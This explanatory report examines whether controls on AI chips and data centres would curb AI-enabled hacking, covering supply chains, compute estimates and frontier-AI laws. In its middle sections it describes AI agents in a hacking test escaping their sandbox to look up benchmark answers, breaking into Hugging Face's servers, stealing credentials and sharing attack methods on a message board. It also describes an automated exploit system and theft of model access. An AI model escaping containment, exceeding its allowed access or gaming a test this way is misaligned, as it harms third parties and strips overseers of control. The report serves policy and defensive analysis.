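# Controlling AI chips and data centres in response to AI-enabled hacking, and what that does to chip demand

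## AI chips, data centres and the hacking incidents of 2026

Compute is the processing power used to build or run artificial intelligence (AI), and the chips that supply it. Governments, companies or international bodies practise compute governance when they track, allocate or restrict compute to steer AI. Before 2026 this mostly meant public funding for chip factories, and export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. A series of AI-enabled cyber incidents followed in 2026, meaning break-ins or disruptions in which an AI model did a substantial part of the work. In some of them, no person directed the model. One proposed remedy was tighter control of chips and data centres. Whether that would help depends on what the hardware does in such an attack, who makes it and who holds it.

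### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations of large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). GPUs were originally designed to draw images, and researchers began training AI on them in earnest around 2010 to 2012. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, need thousands of chips wired together closely enough to work as one machine. An AI data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools that machine.

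Electricity use gives a sense of the scale of AI computing. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculate that a standard system of eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a 20,000-chip machine announced by Amazon's cloud division would need more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. The research organisation Epoch AI put the worldwide figure at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

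Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much compute a job used, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works, and people often confuse the two. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, used both measures. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and owners had to report closely networked clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the reporting threshold.

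Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. The developer runs a vast amount of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The amount of computation rises with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over the data. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, which takes an input, predicts what should come next, and repeats the process. An AI agent, meaning a model set up to take many actions in a row with little or no human approval, runs inference the whole time it works, including when it is breaking into a server.

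A training run takes far more compute than any single use of the model, but a model is used many times. Sastry and colleagues concluded that most AI compute goes to inference, though the company figures behind this are old (Google put the share at 60% of its machine-learning energy for 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud division estimated 90%). More relevant to hacking, they thought that running a single copy of a trained model might take only a few dozen chips, whereas the machines that train such models have tens of thousands.

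### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Companies that sell AI chips usually design them and have other companies manufacture them. Manufacturing starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds machines that can supply it. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication.

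A logic die also needs very fast memory beside it. Three firms make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to the four leading US designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. These four took nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025, and still took 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded it. In the second half of 2025 they also took nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory. Their share of advanced logic wafers was only about 11%, since phones and personal computers use those as well.

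The bottlenecks in 2025 were packaging and then memory, while fabrication had more spare capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, with all three memory makers effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Most finished chips go to a few very large cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They use some of it for their own models and rent out much of the rest. Most AI developers therefore rely on remote access, using chips in someone else's data centre over a network.

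Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce an international AI agreement, that having so few firms makes AI chips easier to control. Every new AI chip passes through a handful of plants, where inspectors could count it and follow it to its destination. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at those plants. An evader could not build a secret factory, at least for now, because a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes that such a regime would start.

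Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use products that nuclear exporters watch, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute whose researchers helped write the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues. Controls would also cover few chips, since high-end AI chips for data centres were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

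Because only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the US government has already been able to restrict sales to China, even though Samsung, one of the three, is based outside the US. China was a major buyer in 2024, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that December. According to Epoch AI, a new round of US export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market.

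### The 2024 case for governing compute

The fullest case for governing AI through compute is still the one by Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, who disagreed among themselves about which controls would be desirable. They start with the growth in compute used to train notable models, which doubled about every six months and increased 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Anyone who wants to build a frontier model therefore needs a great many chips, and they argue that four properties of compute make it a good place for governments to intervene.

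Koopmanschap and Barten argue that compute is detectable because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. However, finding a data centre does not reveal which models it runs, and most data centres also host ordinary computing. Finding every data centre is also difficult. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the 15% as a minimum because the search covered only large facilities.

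Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use it. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because nobody can take back copies once they have been made. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

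Officials can also count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs, while they have no comparable measure of talent or ideas. It is harder to check what a developer did with the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that companies report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

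The last property is the concentrated supply chain, which strengthens the other three because counting chips and excluding buyers can begin at a few factories. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four. They rate the trained model, which carries out the hack, low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability.

Governments can use these properties in three ways. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building and running advanced AI. For instance, chip makers and resellers might have to record every transfer in a registry, so that officials could see who holds how many chips. The second is allocation, or influencing who gets compute. The US has done this since October 2022 by withholding the most relevant chips from Chinese buyers. The third is enforcement, or stopping and punishing breaches of the rules. For example, a manufacturer could limit how many other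 chips each chip can connect to, which would keep a buyer from assembling a cluster large enough for a forbidden training run.

Sastry and colleagues foresaw hacking in their 2024 report, which describes models that might design sophisticated computer viruses or spread through networks like a worm. They proposed acting early, at the training stage, arguing that rules about use would miss too much. A single copy of a model runs on so few chips that finding it is extremely hard, people can pass copies around, and thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. These problems also limit what compute controls can do once a dangerous model exists. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance will be less effective against small deployments, especially where the weights are easy to obtain.

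That concession matters a lot here because an AI-run break-in may well be a small deployment. Compute controls can act early, by affecting which models get built and who gets the chips to build them, or late, by cutting off the chips an attack is running on. The 2024 argument is much stronger for early controls.

### 2026 in outline

- **April:** Anthropic released Mythos, which Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes as a cybersecurity-focused model.
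- **July:** OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped from a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, as Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported on the 22nd.
- **July:** Employees of AI companies put their names to a public petition on AI development.
- **September:** Leaders of AI laboratories called for a slowdown.
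- **16 November:** Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end, with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion.
- **16 November:** The US Commerce Department filed a rule, in force from the 19th, that requires a licence to supply AI chips to data centres that provide significant compute to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

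The two events of 16 November had little in common besides the date. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said its rule was meant to stop restricted buyers from getting round existing chip controls by renting computing power in third countries, and its announcement does not mention hacking. According to Otto, the attackers in Google's report combined frontier models with models hosted on local hardware, and a rule about foreign data centres may not affect either. Anyone choosing a response to the next such incident has to ask whether chip controls would help prevent this kind of harm, and how much they would damage the chip market.

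## Tracing an attack back to the compute it used

To judge whether chip controls would have helped, an investigator first has to find out whose chips ran the model. There are three possibilities. In an in-house attack, a developer's agents break into something while running on the developer's chips. In a commercial-model attack, somebody uses a paid or stolen account to send requests to a model that a company runs in its data centres. In a self-hosted attack, somebody runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on chips they own or rent.

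The victim often cannot distinguish the servers that send an AI agent's commands from the chips that produce them. The commands usually arrive from ordinary servers, sometimes a third party's, while the AI chips may be on another continent. Investigators therefore learn more from accounts, keys and logs than from the network address an attack came from.

### Ruling out ordinary failures

They also have to establish that there was an attack. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for hours, and other American systems failed around the same time. Gil Messing, chief of staff at the security company Check Point, suggested that malicious actors were behind at least some of the failures, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. He offered no evidence but predicted that some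 would emerge.

The evidence so far suggests that maintenance work caused the FAA outage. Rahmanan (2026), in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, reported that the government had found no sign of a cyberattack and that the FAA had preliminarily blamed excessive network traffic, possibly from sites in Texas and Arkansas. A contractor had been installing a router at the Arkansas site. The FAA later told lawmakers that a flawed router set-up and a faulty telecom line had caused the outage, which led to 16,000 cancellations, according to AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*. At the end of November, the agency's main telecommunications contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router (Muntean, 2026, *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*).

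Less is public about the other outages. *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the White House attributed them to separate failures in patching and upgrades. Unless someone finds a different cause, none of the November outages counts as an AI attack or gives a reason to control chips.

### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's chips

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of an in-house attack. It happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. A research collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley, built the test (Decipher, *Inside ExploitGym*, 2026). OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do before choosing safeguards for them.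 An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, did the rest.

The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents looked for the answers online. On 8 July they reached the internet through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages, and worked out that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The attacker's log held more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

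OpenAI's account of the intrusion establishes who controlled the compute, though it gives no chip count, FLOP figure or data centre name. The tests ran in OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI describes no copying of the models' weights to outside machines. The agents also used other people's computers, including a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal, a website screenshot service and Hugging Face's own servers, but only to relay commands or carry them out. The inference behind every command apparently stayed on compute that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time by stopping the test.

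OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the package server offline. OpenAI found that the agents had taken over the server and fixed the problems it found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

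Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security signals from noise. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, or even whether the model was commercial or open-weight. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Two days later, an alert that seemed unrelated went off at OpenAI. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI stopped the test that day, twelve days after the agents reached the internet and a week after the intrusion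 ended. By 25 July it had halted all training and inference on the research model.

OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself while working, were more likely to join an improvised message board where agents swapped credentials and methods. Some allowances were far larger than those in OpenAI's products. The finding comes from a single test with many unsolvable tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere. Still, capping inference per task is a compute control that a developer can adopt without waiting for a law.

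Compute also mattered to the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attacker's log with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. A rule that made it harder to run open-weight models on one's own chips would have hindered Hugging Face's investigation without affecting the attacker.

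### Commercial and local models in one attack

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes an attack system that relied partly on a commercial model and partly on a self-hosted one. The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) explains that the server held data stolen from victims and a program called exploit_agent. The program watches for security patches to popular web applications and compares the code before and after each patch to find the flaw. It then writes and runs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

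Comments in the code were in Russian, and the victims' data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state.

The system clearly existed and sat beside stolen data, but its success rate is harder to judge. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's authors, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that it was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating the whole path from finding a flaw to gaining access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more guarded, describing a system set up to get as far as "an attempted break-in". In a configuration file, the operator called it a pilot.

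The same configuration file had a place for API keys, the secret strings that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. The frontier models therefore ran in someone else's data centre, under accounts that a provider could look up and suspend. The local models ran on hardware the operator could access, which might have been a rented server, an office computer or a hacked machine. Otto does not report who owned that hardware or whether the operator had paid for the keys. Because exploit_agent could use several models, an operator who lost one account could presumably continue with the other models, perhaps less effectively.

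Accounts of the November report often mention a jump in zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Otto adds that the rate earlier in 2026 was 11. Markovic traces the count to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September.

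The monthly totals count zero-days that defenders noticed being exploited, whether or not the attacker used AI. They exclude what exploit_agent did, because it targeted flaws that the makers had just patched. August is only one month, and defenders now have AI too, so they may be noticing more attacks. AI may well explain part of the rise (the OpenAI agents found several zero-days in one product), but the totals cannot show how much.

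### Stolen access to commercial models

An attacker can use someone else's account to access a frontier model without paying or giving a name. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). Google and Mandiant, its incident-response unit, described the trade in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026).

Thieves get API keys through phishing, leaked source code and badly configured systems. Most often they start with an exposed or stolen cloud login token, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access. The victims included banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

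Some thieves also resell stolen access to AI models. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes a service that sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company paid almost $1 million for the computing. In another case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. One attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Several victims had never switched on the AI services the thieves used, so they had little reason to watch for such charges.

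Some intruders also use the victim's cloud hardware. SecurityBrief US reports that one attacker got into a company's cloud account, turned on AI services, rented machines and asked the provider for a larger GPU allowance. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes another who set up a team of agents inside a victim's cloud and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

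This is a serious problem for any control that depends on knowing the customer, because a provider that checked the account holder's identity would have found a real bank or retailer. Spending caps, limits on each key and alerts when someone activates a new AI service are more likely to work, because they respond to what the account does. Google also disabled accounts and other assets in several of the campaigns it found.

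It is less clear how much stolen access is used for hacking. Some thieves use it for their own operations and others resell it. A buyer paying $60 a month may only want to generate computer code cheaply. But John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects the thefts to feed "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

### How much compute an attack needs

Without a published compute figure for either attack, an illustrative estimate has to do. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token, since many large models use only some of their weights at a time. The compute for a job is therefore about

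2 × active parameters × tokens.

An attack that takes one billion tokens, counting everything the agents read and write, would use 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters (2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token × 10<sup>9</sup> tokens). A training run at the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, uses 500,000 times as much.

One billion tokens is an assumption, but two comparisons suggest it is about right. It works out to nearly 59,000 tokens for each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log, though the agents probably did more than the log shows, since Hugging Face could not record what they did inside OpenAI's own network. The thieves who made 500,000 requests in eight hours would also have used one billion tokens if each request averaged 2,000.

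Converting FLOP to chip-hours also requires assuming a chip's peak speed, here 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the share of that peak it achieves, here between 5% and 40%. Inference often falls well short of the peak because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The attack takes about 140 chip-hours at 40% and about 1,100 at 5%, so a server with eight chips would finish in 17 hours at the higher rate and just under six days at the lower. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the attack would cost between about $420 and $3,300. Buying the same billion tokens from a commercial provider at an assumed $10 per million would cost $10,000, which is a tenth of what some victims of stolen access lost in a day.

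Memory may set a higher minimum number of chips than arithmetic does. A model with 100 billion active parameters might have a trillion in total, all of which must be loaded into memory. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This is consistent with the few dozen chips that Sastry and colleagues allowed for one copy of a model.

Even if the estimate is far too low, no plausible limit on the quantity of chips would leave attackers short of compute for inference. An attack a hundred times larger would still use only 1/5,000 of the compute of that training run. Ten thousand attacks of the original size in a year would occupy between about 160 and 1,300 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. An eight-chip server is 12,500 times slower than the cluster that an owner would have had to report under the executive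 order.

### Which controls could reach each kind of attack

The table sets out what the main controls could do in principle, supposing that someone enforces them well.

| Control | In-house attack | Commercial-model attack | Self-hosted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties above a compute threshold | Yes, if they cover internal testing | Yes, through the model's developer | Only before the developer publishes the weights |
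| Export controls on chips | No, if the developer may buy the chips | No, if the provider may buy the chips | Barely, because so few chips are enough |
| Identity checks on customers | No, the user is the developer itself | Yes for paid accounts, no for stolen ones | Yes for rented chips, no for owned or hijacked ones |
| On-chip controls, which report or limit a chip's use | Little, because the use looks normal | Little, for the same reason | Little, and only on chips that have them |
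| Cutting off the compute | Yes, by stopping the run | Yes, account by account | Yes for rented chips; owned ones have to be found and seized |

In-house attacks are the easiest to stop, because one known organisation controls the model and the compute. A regulator can order it to act, and California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking. In July, those who could have stopped the hacking did not know about it. More control over chips would not have revealed it, but a duty to monitor internal tests and halt them at the first sign of escape might have. That duty would have to cover unreleased models, because OpenAI never intended to release the one that did most of the damage.

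When an attacker uses a commercial model, the company running the model is better placed to trace and stop the attack than whoever made or sold the chips. It can read the requests, see a sudden jump in use and close an account within minutes. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether the model is writing an exploit or a cover letter, so the two would be hard to distinguish with a function built into the hardware.

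If an attacker runs a model on rented chips, the cloud company has a record of the customer and the payment, which may help investigators afterwards. But a tenant with one or two servers looks like thousands of others, and the company may be unable to see what the model writes. If the attacker owns the chips, investigators have no provider to ask. The remaining opportunity to intervene comes earlier, when a developer trains the model and decides whether to publish its weights. Whether a compute threshold would have covered the local models in exploit_agent depends on which models they were and how much compute was used to train them.

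## Choosing which models a rule covers

A rule for AI developers has to define which models it covers, or a spam filter would face the same requirements as a frontier model. Most lawmakers have used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. In the summer of 2026, the White House and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, each tried to define covered models by their capabilities instead.

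### Counting the compute in a training run

A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross a threshold. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that inference also needs. In training, the chips then work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

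For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The example model's training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and about a quarter of the 10<sup>26</sup> in American rules. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after about 8.3 trillion training tokens and the American one after 83 trillion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Training the example model on 10,000 chips, each managing 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would take about 69 days and roughly $50 million in rent, so nobody would do it by accident.

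The formula covers only the main training run. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower data, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate the attempts as well as to train on them. A law may cover a model only if it counts these later stages. The example model would cross the American threshold if its developer spent another 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on these stages.

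### Laws with a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains. The developer must also notify the European Commission once it knows it is building such a model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

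These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The AI Omnibus, a later law, postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. But those rules concern uses of AI. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Staffing may be a bigger problem. Lawfare cites a report by Pour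 Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

The American figure of 10<sup>26</sup> comes from Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order revoked in January 2025. Several states have since put it into law. According to Alston & Bird, California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the act took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that the 10<sup>26</sup> includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. It also includes integer operations, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

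SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face hacking if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which seems likely for a leading developer's research model.

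However, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, even if its threshold covered the model. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack on that scale would qualify, but nothing public suggests that the July attack came close. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and lawyers could dispute whether ExploitGym was such a test.

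New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a frontier model and the same revenue test as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and the negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which it defines as narrowly as California does. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size.

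Illinois has passed a very similar law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires outside audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since frontier model developers will operate in all of them.

Congress has not passed a threshold. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its threshold is also 10<sup>26</sup>, with heavier duties for developers that earn and spend more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. This definition would fit the Hugging Face break-in much better than the state laws do.

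### Rules that test what a model can do

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals specifically with hacking. Signed on 2 June 2026, it gave agencies 60 days to design a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

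Developers of those models can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", which get it early partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later still. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or pre-approval.

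Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), would make access compulsory. He introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026 alongside a separate bill on data centres. S.5061 covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, in the federal standards agency NIST, would design the tests. At least 21 days before release, the developer would have to give the NSA the model's weights and the software needed to run them. The developer would also have to enter the model in a federal registry.

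The fine for withholding access would be at least $100,000 a day. Before enforcing it, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A company that sells access through its own data centres could comply, but one that has published the model's weights could not withdraw it.

Under the bill, the NSA could offer guidance that the developer would be free to ignore, but it could not block a release. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), found that the bill also does not specify what happens if 21 days are too few for the tests, or how a developer could dispute a result. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

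The table compares the main American and European rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Models covered | Status | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | In effect since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
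| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Bill, sent to House committees in July | Publish a framework and commission yearly audits |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models that the NSA director designates after classified hacking tests | In effect, voluntary | Offer access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
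| Secure AI Act | Models that perform well at dangerous tasks | Bill, introduced in the Senate in July | Give the NSA access at least 21 days before release |

A capability test measures what a regulator is worried about, so it can cover a small model that hacks well and leave out a large one that does not. But it can only be run once the model has been built. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then it may already have caused harm, or thieves may have copied it. A rule based on training compute can apply earlier, because a developer can work out that figure in advance. California's definition applies as soon as a company starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold.

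The July break-in shows why this timing matters. Executive Order 14409 and the Secure AI Act both schedule government access around a model's release, so neither would have required anyone outside OpenAI to look at its unreleased research model before the agents got out.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Publishing a hacking benchmark helps developers train for it and may give attackers ideas, but developers cannot check their own models against a classified benchmark. In an August 2026 letter, senators warned that the most capable American models could face "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They asked for a clear public framework.

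### How well training compute predicts hacking ability

Training compute is probably a decent guide to a model's hacking ability when the differences are very large. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which would be a poor choice for breaking into a server. The dispute is about models whose compute is within a factor of ten or a hundred of each other, which legal thresholds have to separate.

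Critics point first to inference. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari argues that developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. An ability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that uses more compute at inference. Ansari offers these figures as a possibility, not a measurement, but if they are right, a model with that ability could fall far below both thresholds.

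Hacking suits repeated attempts particularly well because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 87%.

At 10 million tokens per attempt, the whole effort would use one billion tokens, the same as the illustrative attack in the previous section. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a system will often fail in the same way each time. Still, a model that is weak at hacking but has a large inference budget may be more dangerous than its training compute suggests, and none of the thresholds in the table include inference compute.

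The 2026 incidents are consistent with this objection but do not prove it. OpenAI found a link between larger reasoning allowances and use of the message board, which is evidence about the agents' behaviour, not about how much better they became at hacking. Google's exploit_agent is an example of scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Writing this software takes almost no compute, so a compute threshold does not account for the difference it makes.

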